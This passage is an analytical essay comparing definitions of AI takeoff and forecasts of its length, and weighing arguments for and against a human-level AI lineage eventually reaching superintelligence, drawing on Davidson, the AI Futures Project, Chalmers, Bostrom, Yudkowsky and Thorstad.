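These figures change if the 20% and the 100% refer to AI research rather than to the whole economy. For AI research, Davidson gave about a 10% chance to a takeoff of less than a year, 30% to less than three years and 70% to less than ten, and his median was five years instead of three. The median is longer because takeoff measured this way starts earlier. He expects AI research to be easier to automate than most other work, so by the time AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it can already do much more than 20% of AI research.

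The numbers are now mainly of historical interest. With the settings Davidson chose, his model predicted AGI in about 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), newer data on computing power and algorithms bring that forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Davidson's own calculations suggest this might make takeoff faster. His median assumption was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ calculations. If it took about 10³¹, his probability of a takeoff shorter than one year would rise from 25% to 40%, and of one shorter than three years from 50% to 70%.

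Davidson's takeoff ends almost exactly where Bostrom's begins, at human-level AI. Davidson's endpoint is an AI that can do every cognitive task as well as a human professional, so his takeoff doesn't include the further progress to superintelligence. He separately estimates that this progress would take less than a year, unless people choose to go more slowly. His main reason is that AGI would multiply the effort going into AI software more than tenfold, when software efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

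### Milestones in AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has largely given up the term "AGI" in its modelling. It uses a series of milestones instead:

- An automated coder can do all the coding at a company that is trying to build AGI.
- A superhuman AI researcher can do all of the company's AI research, including choosing which experiments to run and working out what they show.
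- A superintelligent AI researcher is further ahead of the company's best human researcher than that person is ahead of a median colleague, by a factor of two.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- A superintelligence is ahead of the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between those people and the median professional.

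In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) counts a company as having an automated coder once the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. This milestone is easier to picture than "human-level intelligence", but outsiders could hardly check it, because no company is likely to make the choice in public.

A top-expert-dominating AI need only match the best experts, so it is not yet superintelligent under the working definition. The project's last milestone is a reasonable numerical version of "far better than the best human experts", provided somebody can measure the gaps.

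The project usually measures takeoff from the automated coder to superintelligence. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, gave a 30% chance that this would take less than a year and a 60% chance of less than three years. The project's model, run with his settings, gave 26% and 43%. Lifland raised the figures mostly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. His median was about two years, and Kokotajlo's was about a year and a half.

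In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August the AI Futures Project changed the model to account for the need to train a new AI before a company can benefit from better software. This made takeoff somewhat slower in the model and very fast takeoffs less likely, although Kokotajlo and Lifland still expect it to be faster than that. Brendan Halstead, who contributed his own forecast for the first time, capped the time from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI at two, five or ten years in some of his simulations, because AI might speed up chip production. In a quarter of them he set a minimum of six months, to allow for delays that nobody has thought to model.

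The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. They don't include the chance that governments or companies deliberately slow it down, so they can't be used to estimate how often takeoff would end that way.

Even people who use these milestones differ on when takeoff begins. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts everything up to the superhuman AI researcher as "timelines", and only what follows as takeoff. In an interview recorded in July 2026 and summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), "takeoff" refers to a single event, the full automation of AI research. Kokotajlo's median for that event was the end of 2028. A reader who took this as a forecast of the end of takeoff would think he expects superintelligence much sooner than he does.

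### Power and physical technology

Some critics of Bostrom's definition care more about what an AI could do to everyone else than about how intelligent it is. They object that we can't tell from either of his markers when an AI would have a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to impose its will on the rest of the world. They prefer to start takeoff with an AI that can match an average engineer in at least one messy, real-world field of science, and end it with one strong enough to stop anyone from deploying a competitor.

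Another definition, from the discussion of "slow" takeoff, has takeoff start when senior people in government realize that AGI and superintelligence are approaching. It ends when a set of AI systems is capable of taking over the world. The commenter who proposed it cares about this period because governments could take unprecedented action during it and still affect the outcome.

That is a good reason to forecast the period, but a poor basis for a general definition, because the dates depend on who is in office and how well institutions could fight a rogue AI. The same AI could begin a takeoff under one president and not under another. Many people also think even a superintelligence couldn't take over the world, and if they are right, takeoff in this sense would never end.

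Cotra prefers to look at physical technology. She asks how fast fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft would advance once AI could do all of their scientists' intellectual work. She measures this as the number of years' worth of progress made in each calendar year, based on the average pace of the last 20 years. On a typical fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes, then produces centuries' worth of inventions within months, weeks or even days. On a slow view, AI has to automate the physical production of chips and everything else it runs on before the feedback loop starts, but the world would still become unrecognisable within years. Many people who doubt that AI is an existential threat expect automation to speed up science only modestly, or just to prevent a slowdown that would otherwise come.

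Her measure distinguishes between people who seem to agree. Two people may both expect "AGI" in 2028, while one expects a small rise in economic growth and the other expects interstellar probes in 2030. But it gives a rate rather than start and end dates, so forecasters have to choose how high the rate must go before takeoff is over. They could use Alexander's mark of a century of progress in a single year.

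### How the markers change the forecast

The published estimates look as though they disagree about speed. Much of the difference comes from where each forecaster starts and stops the clock.

| Forecast | Start | End | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy | AI could do all of them | 3 years |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20% of tasks in AI research | AI could do all of them | 5 years |
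| Davidson, 2023 | AGI, at the level of a human professional | Superintelligence | Less than 1 year |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | About 2 years |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | About 1.5 years |
| Metaculus crowd, October 2025 | Weak AGI | First superintelligent AI | 32.6 months |

Metaculus's 32.6 months is about three times Davidson's upper figure for what sounds like the same interval. Metaculus forecasters may expect slower progress, but their interval starts when an AI passes a test made up of a set of exams and a video game, while Davidson's starts when an AI can do every cognitive task as well as a professional. A system could pass Metaculus's test and still have most of Davidson's 20%-to-100% period ahead of it.

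Cotra has noticed the same effect in conversation. People who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean something milder by it, so they also seem to expect a long takeoff. If they used a stricter definition, the same expectations about the world would give a later date for AGI and a shorter takeoff.

With better definitions, people would still disagree, but about AI rather than about what the terms mean. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they share a definition.

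### Why takeoff must be able to stall

If takeoff ends only when a superintelligence exists, then the most capable system in the world on the day takeoff ends is already superintelligent. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether that system will probably become superintelligent afterwards.

Weaker systems, such as an AGI stored on a disk, can still exist after a takeoff of this kind ends. But for the best available system, the question makes sense only if takeoff can also end in another way.

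Davidson's definition allows this, though not very helpfully. His takeoff ends when AI can do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and progress might be at its fastest on that day. His best guess is that superintelligence would follow within a year. Anyone who accepted both his definition and his guess would conclude that the leading system, or a successor built from it, will almost certainly become superintelligent soon, but largely because the definition ends takeoff while AI is still improving.

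Takeoff could stall before AI becomes superintelligent, since explosive growth must end somehow, as Ord's account of it makes clear. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, the explosion fizzles out after AI has taken over all AI research, and reaching superintelligence takes further increases in computing power. In others, AI goes from taking over all AI research to superintelligence in only months.

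People could also cause a stall deliberately. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, AI development pauses in the mid-2030s at top-expert-dominating AI, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. If progress stayed at or below its earlier pace for a year, takeoff would be over, and the world would be full of pre-superintelligent systems that somebody might later improve. By Christiano's measure, however, takeoff could be well under way, because the scenario's economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments later cap its growth at one doubling a year.

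(The scenario's authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening. It is useful here because it separates a halt in AI capabilities from a halt in their effects.)

### A definition based on the pace of progress

The working definition of takeoff is based on the speed of AI progress. Takeoff begins when AI research done by AI raises frontier progress to at least twice its earlier rate and keeps it there for six months. The start date is the beginning of those six months. Takeoff ends when the first superintelligence exists (a completed takeoff) or when progress falls back to its pre-takeoff rate or lower and stays there for a year (a stalled takeoff). The end date of a stalled takeoff is the beginning of that year.

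Doubling is a choice rather than a natural boundary. In the discussion of "slow" takeoff, one commenter noted that some people would say takeoff starts when AI research reaches twice its normal speed, and others when it reaches ten times. A smaller speedup than doubling would be hard to tell from ordinary variation, and a tenfold speedup might come only when takeoff was nearly over. Anthropic has also chosen a sustained doubling as a test. The six-month requirement is there because progress at the frontier is uneven. One unusually good model can raise the record by several months' worth of progress in a day, and the next few months may bring none.

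The Epoch Capabilities Index is probably the best available measure of progress for this definition. The research organisation Epoch AI builds it by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score. The units are arbitrary, but models released several years apart are scored on the same scale. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the leading score at 161, rising by about 15 points a year. With that rate as the baseline, takeoff would require a pace of 30 points a year, or a rise of at least 15 points in six months, caused by AI's own research. A stall would be a later year in which the index rose by 15 points or fewer.

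Doubling the yearly gain on this index is a bigger change than it may sound, because in the AI Futures Project's model every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. A steady 15 points a year therefore already means exponential growth in effective compute, and 30 points a year would mean that each tenfold increase took half as long. The project warns that treating capability as if it depended on a single quantity called "training compute" is becoming harder to defend.

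The answer depends heavily on which period sets the "earlier rate". Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the leading score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. If the newer rate is 15 points a year, the older one was about 7.9, and doubling it gives a takeoff threshold of 15.8. Progress since April 2024 has been within a point a year of that threshold, which suggests that takeoff almost began that spring. If the earlier rate is instead the pace since April 2024, that pace would still have to double for takeoff to begin.

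The 2024 speed-up should not count as a takeoff, even if a revised index put it at exactly double, because the working definition requires the cause to be AI systems doing AI research. In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave a more ordinary explanation. He thought companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its training strengthens whatever earns a reward. He expected the effect to fade as reinforcement learning came to use most of the computing power available for training. The pace had not clearly fallen by August 2026, so that prediction looks doubtful, or at least early. But even if his explanation is wrong, the models of 2024 were doing too little AI research to be a likely cause.

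For these reasons, the baseline is 15 points a year. It stays fixed because takeoff could go unnoticed if the baseline moved. If the pace rose by 40% every year, it would go from 15 points to 21, then to about 29, then to about 41. No year would be twice as fast as the one before, but after three increases, progress would be nearly three times as fast as at the start.

The cause is harder to settle than the baseline. Suppose the pace reaches 32 points a year just after companies have doubled their spending on chips. A sensible rule is to estimate what the pace would be if AI did none of the research. If most of the extra 17 points would disappear, AI labour is the main cause and takeoff has begun. If the chips alone would have raised the pace to 28, takeoff hasn't begun. Nobody can observe the pace without AI research, so settling when takeoff began could depend on a company's internal records.

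The definition has other awkward cases. If the pace doubled and then settled at 20 points a year, takeoff would continue indefinitely because the pace would never return to 15. This is tolerable, since AI would still be improving unusually fast. If the index rose by 15 points a year all the way to superintelligence, no takeoff would have occurred under the definition, though Bostrom would say there had been one. In a very fast takeoff, superintelligence might arrive before the six months were up. Takeoff would still count as starting on the first day of the doubled pace if that pace then held, but people could confirm this only after takeoff had ended.

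### One invented timeline

To see how much the definitions can differ, suppose a developer starts using an AGI for its own work in month 0 and releases it in month 5. From month 8, the AGI's contribution to research doubles the pace of progress. In month 26, the pace returns to normal and stays there, and nobody has built a superintelligence.

To apply the other definitions, suppose also that AI could already do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks a year before month 0 and can do all of them, at a professional's level, by month 20. The company has an automated coder in month 6 and a superhuman AI researcher in month 15. In month 9, senior officials realize what is happening. No AI becomes capable of taking over the world. Most firms are slow to use what AI can do, so world output never grows by more than 6% a year. The table shows the situation in month 38.

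| Definition | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: human level to superintelligence | Month 0, or slightly earlier | Not yet |
| Christiano: from the first four-year doubling of output to the first one-year doubling | Not yet | Not yet |
| Davidson: 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Month −12 | Month 20 |
| AI Futures Project: automated coder to superintelligence | Month 6 | Not yet |
| METR: superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence and beyond | Month 15 | Not yet |
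| Full automation of AI research as a single event | Month 15 | Month 15 |
| Strategic advantage: government wake-up to AI capable of takeover | Month 9 | Not yet |
| Cotra: pace of physical technology once AI can do scientists' thinking | Month 20 | No fixed end |
| Working definition | Month 8 | Month 26 |

Under the strict reading, a takeoff must reach superintelligence, so even the start dates in the first row and the AI Futures row are provisional.

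The choice also changes the risk that a forecaster should report. At the 2% a year used in the two-forecaster example, the risk between release in month 5 and the end of takeoff is about 2.5% if takeoff ends in month 20, as it does under Davidson's definition, and about 3.5% if it ends in month 26. Under Bostrom's definition, takeoff has not ended by month 38, so the risk has reached about 5.4% and is still rising, although progress has been ordinary for a year.

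The working definition gives clear dates, but only in hindsight. In month 10, an observer would see two months at the doubled pace and couldn't know whether it would last. The start can be confirmed only in month 14, when the pace has stayed doubled for six months. By then a third of the 18-month takeoff has passed, and the AGI has been on the market for nine months. A government that waited for confirmation would have twelve months left to act before takeoff ended, and it wouldn't know how long it had.

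The stall takes even longer to confirm. Progress returns to normal in month 26, but a few months at that pace could mean that the next big model is late, so the definition requires a full year of normal progress. No one can say until month 38 that takeoff ended in month 26. If the pace had doubled again in month 33, the same takeoff would still have been under way. If it doubled again in month 45, that would be a second takeoff, possibly started by the best system left over from the first.

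## The case that a surviving system will become superintelligent

An AGI that survives a stalled takeoff can still do AI research. Some people expect this research to lead to superintelligence eventually, because each improvement makes the system, or the next model in its lineage, better at finding another. The philosopher David Chalmers has set out this reasoning most carefully, while Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky have tried to work out what would determine how fast the process goes.

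### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

- There will be AI before long.
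- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

If all three are true, AI++ will exist before too long. By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. Each premise assumes there are no "defeaters", meaning anything that stops humans or AIs from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a successful ban on AI research.

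He gives two arguments that AI is possible. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. If an AGI has survived takeoff, this premise is already true. The working definition of superintelligence (far better than the best human experts) falls somewhere between AI+ and AI++. To become superintelligent, the surviving system therefore has to reach AI+ and then go part of the way to AI++.

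Whether AI leads to AI+ depends on how people made the AI. Chalmers points out that sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't create greater intelligence. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because a more accurate copy of an average brain would still have average intelligence. Machine learning is easier to extend, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, and Chalmers expects this to produce AI+. The leading models of 2026 all come from machine learning, which supports his premise that AI will lead to AI+. A stall in progress would be some evidence against it, since developers would presumably have tried these extensions already.

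Chalmers argues that AI+ leads to AI++ through repeated design. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its designers by some margin, so it is a better designer than they are and can build a system that exceeds it by at least the same margin. That system can then do the same. The argument assumes what Chalmers calls a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

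The thesis makes a large difference. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations produce a hundredfold increase. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he replies that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. Alan Turing's brain was not so different from an average person's, yet Turing helped to invent the computer and the average person would have invented nothing important. This is suggestive but fairly weak evidence, because it compares two designers at one moment and doesn't show how much harder the next design problem would be for a cleverer designer.

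In his reply to 26 commentaries, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis the key issue and is mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on it. He also retells a Berkeley teacher's parody, in which a "superteacher" surpasses every teacher at teaching. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen, probably because pupils' brains limit what even a perfect teacher can achieve. The AI case differs because a designer can change the "brain" as well as the lessons. But the parody shows that Good's style of argument isn't enough by itself, and that the conclusion depends on how hard AI is to improve. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that both Chalmers and Bostrom rely on scientifically implausible assumptions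 about growth.

The argument doesn't depend on intelligence being a single quantity. Chalmers shows that it also works for a narrower ability, such as programming, if better programmers can create still better programmers. Other abilities would then improve too if they correlate with programming skill, or if a good enough programmer can build systems that have them. A surviving AGI that became a brilliant programmer but remained a mediocre negotiator would not be superintelligent. It would have to use its programming skill to build a model that could negotiate well.

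Self-improvement may also require a minimum level of ability to start. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann proposed that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, suggest that self-improving AI has a similar threshold, which a system can cross only if it has an adequate description of its own workings that it can use to plan changes. They find no evidence that current language models have such a description. Most attempts at self-improvement so far have been "weak", meaning that the AI gets better at its tasks while its method of improving stays the same, and the gains soon level off. This is a reason to doubt that an AGI could improve indefinitely without help. The problem is smaller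 for a lineage, because human researchers can supply tests, tools and new designs whenever the AI gets stuck.

If takeoff stalled because governments banned further research, the ban would be a defeater, and Chalmers's argument would yield no prediction until it ended. He admits that the line between a system that is prevented from using an ability and one that never had it can be blurry, and that a shortage of resources could fall on either side. A supporter could therefore blame almost any stall on a defeater, which makes the argument hard to refute but less useful for prediction. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, such as people or AIs deciding not to build the next system.

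### Bostrom's formula and Yudkowsky's evidence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposes that the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Doubling the effort doubles the rate if recalcitrance stays the same, but leaves it unchanged if recalcitrance also doubles.

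*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017), a critique of Bostrom, gives the formula as dI/dt = O/R, where I is intelligence, O is optimisation power and R is recalcitrance. Optimisation power comes partly from people and partly from the system, and the system's share grows as it becomes more intelligent. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that recalcitrance may rise too, because the system makes the easy improvements first. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear.

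Suppose a surviving system has an intelligence of 1 on a scale where superintelligence starts at 10, does all the research on itself, and starts out growing in intelligence by 0.1 a year. With constant recalcitrance, it becomes superintelligent in about 23 years. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to its intelligence, it takes 90 years. Benthall is right that the second case is not an explosion, but the system still becomes superintelligent. Recalcitrance would prevent that only if it rose so steeply that it effectively capped the system's intelligence below 10.

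Benthall does find ceilings of this sort for some kinds of improvement. An exact probability calculation can't be made more accurate, for example, and no program can run faster than its hardware allows. He concludes that an AI trying to become better at prediction would mainly need faster hardware and better data. His argument rules out some scenarios in which a program becomes superintelligent just by rewriting its own code, but it doesn't rule out superintelligence in a lineage of systems that gets new chips and data every year.

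The formula also helps to distinguish between kinds of stall. If a war destroyed half the world's chip factories, optimisation power would fall, then recover as people rebuilt them. If researchers had used up all the easy ideas, recalcitrance would have risen, and the surviving system would need more effort for each further gain. It might supply that effort by running more copies of itself, even if no copy became cleverer.

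But Bostrom's formula doesn't specify how high recalcitrance is. Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, looked for evidence in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asks how large the returns are when a mind invests thinking in getting better at thinking. Much of his evidence comes from human evolution. Natural selection got from the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees to humans in a few million years, with fairly few genetic changes, and the benefits of greater intelligence don't seem to have run out along the way. Yet natural selection didn't reinvest its gains, since more intelligent apes did not make the selection process itself more effective. Yudkowsky expects a process that does reinvest its gains to go much faster.

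Christiano has objected that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for skill at science or engineering, so the gap between them and humans may tell us little about AI, which developers optimise for usefulness at every stage. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will make a sudden leap like the one from chimpanzees to humans, but a weaker reason to doubt a gradual gain of the same size. A bigger problem here is that the evolutionary record stops at humans, so it shows that large gains were available only up to human level, and a surviving AGI needs large gains beyond that to become superintelligent.

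### How a human-level system could improve

Suppose the surviving system does AI research about as well as a typical trained researcher. Its owner would first copy it. A human researcher takes decades to raise and educate, but a copy of an AI is ready as soon as a computer has loaded it, and it starts with everything the original has learned. Ten thousand copies could each work on a different idea at the same time. Each copy could also think faster on faster chips.

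The copies could then share what they learn. If one spent a week finding out that a promising training method doesn't work, the rest could read its notes in seconds. Genewein and colleagues point out that identical AIs can share even more directly, by averaging the changes that each one's experience would make to its weights. Human colleagues have to explain things in words, and lose a lot by doing so.

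So far the owner has a larger, faster and better-informed team. To make the AI itself more capable, the team has to improve the next model. Genewein and colleagues describe three forms of recursive improvement, which they name after the ways in which humans became more capable:

- **Genetic improvement** changes the AI's code or the design of its hardware. If the copies find an algorithm that halves the computing power needed for training, the developer can train a larger model on the same chips.
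- **Memetic improvement** comes from reusing the results of earlier thinking, such as proofs, software tools and worked solutions. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi this way. It searched ahead for better moves than its first guesses, then trained on them, so its next search started from better guesses. Its basic design never changed.
- **Cooperative improvement** comes from division of labour. Specialists do the same work with fewer resources, and the savings pay for more specialists. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had spent his days growing food, even with all the right books.

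If an AI system develops a better model, that model can take over the research and repeat the cycle. In recent history, human capabilities grew mostly through culture and cooperation, and genetic change was much too slow to matter. Changes to a system's underlying design might matter more for AI, because researchers can rewrite code in an afternoon. It is harder to judge how much AIs can improve by cooperating. Groups of AIs today seem to gain mostly from working in parallel, and their specialisation is often superficial.

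Recursive improvement is only one of four pathways that Genewein and colleagues describe from AGI to superintelligence. Each would affect a surviving system differently.

| Pathway | What would happen to the surviving system | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power, larger models and more data | Developers would train larger versions of it | How much capability the extra scale would buy |
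| A new kind of algorithm | Developers would rebuild it on new principles, or abandon it | When a breakthrough will come, and what new problems it will bring |
| Groups of AGIs acting together | It could stay the same while many copies worked as one organisation | What abilities will emerge from very large groups |
| Recursive improvement | It would help to build the next model in its lineage | Whether the gains will explode, fade or do something in between |

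The variety of pathways is one of the best reasons to expect a stall to be temporary. If larger models stopped getting better, companies would have more reason to look for new algorithms, and an AGI could help them look. A stall would be permanent only if every pathway were blocked. However, the pathways are not independent. A shortage of chips would leave less computing power for large models, experiments with new algorithms and running copies of the AGI.

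Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will plateau at or near human level, at least if groups of AIs count. They are much less sure about recursive improvement, which they say could stall fairly quickly, perhaps because nobody can test superhuman systems well enough to tell which changes are improvements.

### Could copies alone be enough?

A surviving AGI might not need to improve to become superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues consider millions or billions of human-level AGIs running at many times human speed, and find it hard to argue that together they wouldn't amount to superintelligence.

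The amount of work is large enough for their higher bar. Thirty thousand experts would do 300,000 years of work in ten years. A million copies running at ten times human speed would do 10 million years of work in a single year, more than 30 times as much. If the cost of running an AGI falls fourfold a year, an owner who can afford 10,000 copies when takeoff ends could afford about 10 million five years later on the same budget.

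But the experts' work may be better. If a thousand average chess players voted on every move, they would probably still lose to the world champion. A thousand average mathematicians might likewise do worse than the best one on a problem that depends on one very difficult idea. The higher bar doesn't avoid this problem, because the human side can use its best individual or a group of the best size, whichever does better. Genewein and colleagues note that brute force fails on many problems, and that it is unclear whether a crowd of near-identical AIs would gain much from working together. Human groups benefit from their members' differences as well as their numbers.

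The argument is much stronger for a system that is already close to superintelligence. If the AGI matches the best human experts at almost everything, a million fast copies are a million fast experts, and poor coordination is the main thing that could hold them back. Genewein and colleagues say that even one such system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their definition of AGI and their higher bar. If the AGI only matches a typical person at many tasks, its owner may have an enormous organisation with too few brilliant staff.

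The argument also depends on what counts as one system. Genewein and colleagues count the whole group of copies, but if each copy is judged separately, adding more can't produce a superintelligence. Chalmers stipulated in 2010 that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence, so on his definition faster chips wouldn't turn an AGI into a superintelligence either. But he later accepted that the practical difference might be small. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, and thinks it would be far beyond us, perhaps as far as we are beyond a dog.

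If a group of copies does count, a surviving system could become superintelligent just because its owner bought more computers. A takeoff that seemed to have stalled might already have been complete if somebody was running enough well-coordinated copies.

### The argument from time

A system that survives a stall has no deadline for becoming superintelligent, so it doesn't have to improve quickly or do most of the research itself. As long as chips and methods keep getting better, however slowly, somebody can use them to build a better version of it.

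A stall under the working definition may not be very slow, because progress could continue at the pre-takeoff rate of about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose the surviving system is 45 points short of superintelligence, a figure invented for this example. Its lineage would get there in three years if it stalled at 15 points a year, in fifteen years if it stalled at 3, and never if it stalled at zero.

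Past trends suggest how long further progress might take if it slowed. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing that chips provide per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade, and better algorithms have added roughly a threefold gain each year. Together these make effective compute grow about tenfold a year, so a thousandfold increase takes three years. If spending stopped growing and algorithms stopped improving, the same increase would take about 17 years from better chips alone. If chips also improved by only 10% a year, it would take about 72 years.

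Nobody knows whether a thousandfold increase would be enough, or whether chips would keep improving after a stall. But the calculation shows that slow progress can still produce a large increase over time. Someone who thinks a stall will be permanent has to explain why all these improvements would stop, or why they would stop making AI more capable.

The argument's weakness is that "eventually" can be a very long time. The economist Robin Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant, because human intelligence and culture are already growing and would reach any level in the end. For example, IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade. Chalmers replied that this would add only 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people at the level of AI+ but nothing like AI++. His own claim had a time limit of centuries. If people who argue that a surviving system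 will become superintelligent drop the time limit, their claim becomes easier to defend but less useful to anyone planning for the next twenty years.

Having no deadline also doesn't make superintelligence certain, because the lineage could end first. Suppose that in each year after a stall there is a 2% chance that the lineage becomes superintelligent and a 1% chance that something ends it for good, such as a catastrophe or a lasting ban. It then has about a two in three chance of ever becoming superintelligent, but only about an 18% chance of doing so within ten years. These figures are made up, but they show how someone could reasonably think that superintelligence will probably happen eventually but probably not soon.

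After a completed takeoff, a superintelligence might find it easy to upgrade an older AGI, if anyone had reason to want that. But however takeoff ends, most of these arguments are about a series of systems rather than any single system. In Chalmers's argument, each system creates the next one and is not itself transformed. Even if all his premises are true, the surviving AGI may only be an ancestor of the superintelligence, and it might have its own reasons not to build a replacement.

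## The case that progress may stop short of superintelligence

A system that survives a stalled takeoff has no deadline for becoming superintelligent, so only an obstacle that stops progress permanently or delays it by centuries would keep it below that level. Many people have described obstacles to AI progress, but most were arguing against a sudden intelligence explosion, and few claim that progress will stop.

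### Thorstad's objections to explosive growth

In a 2024 paper, the philosopher David Thorstad makes one of the most detailed cases against an intelligence explosion. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, but doubts that self-improvement will then make it orders of magnitude more intelligent at an ever faster rate. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such claims start out so unlikely that they need very strong evidence. As a warning, he cites a 1960 model in which world population would become infinite by 2026 if its growth kept accelerating.

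Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find because researchers find the easiest ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved, compared with less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep chips improving at the same pace rose eighteen-fold. He thinks AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than from whoever is working on them.

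If this argument is right, progress slows but does not stop. Suppose the first improvement to a surviving system takes a year, and each later one takes 20% longer than the one before. Ten improvements take about 26 years, and twenty take about 187. The slowdown therefore matters more if the system needs many improvements. Thorstad accepts that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. An AGI that already matches most experts might need little more than that to meet the working definition of superintelligence, which requires much less intelligence than he has in mind.

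A single slow step can also hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time were eliminated and the rest stayed the same, the algorithm would run only ten times faster. Thorstad expects AI research to have slow steps like this, since nobody can make mines, factories and power stations thousands of times more efficient overnight. He writes in one place that a bottleneck would slow self-improvement, and in another that just one would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. Both can be true, because an explosion requires progress to keep accelerating. Research that settled at ten times its old speed would still be very fast, but it would no longer be accelerating. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives another reason to expect a delay, the difficulty of getting many AI researchers to work productively on one project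 at once.

Physical limits are different because some of them are permanent. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that packing them more tightly makes circuits overheat. But a permanent limit keeps the surviving system below superintelligence only if the limit is low enough. A human brain fits inside a skull and uses about as much power as a dim light bulb, so it would be an odd coincidence if the limit for an entire data centre were only slightly above human intelligence. Thorstad doesn't claim that it is. He concludes that growth will slow while people look for ways around each limit, and perhaps afterwards too.

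His last argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors in a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

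This evidence depends heavily on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are roughly logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, and a steady rise in rating means exponentially better odds. Other scales exaggerate the slowdown because they have a maximum. No model can score more than 100% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so yearly gains had to shrink as models got close. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) reports that these gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on research and development rose almost fivefold.

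Even so, if Thorstad is right about hardware, slow growth could be almost as bad as a halt. Suppose that capability depends on tenfold increases in effective compute, as in the AI Futures Project's model, and that a surviving system needs three more to become superintelligent. At the recent pace, that would take three years. Suppose instead that the world adds a fixed amount of compute each year, equal to all it had when takeoff stalled. The first tenfold increase would then take 9 years, the second another 90 and the third another 900, so superintelligence would be about a thousand years away even though progress never stopped.

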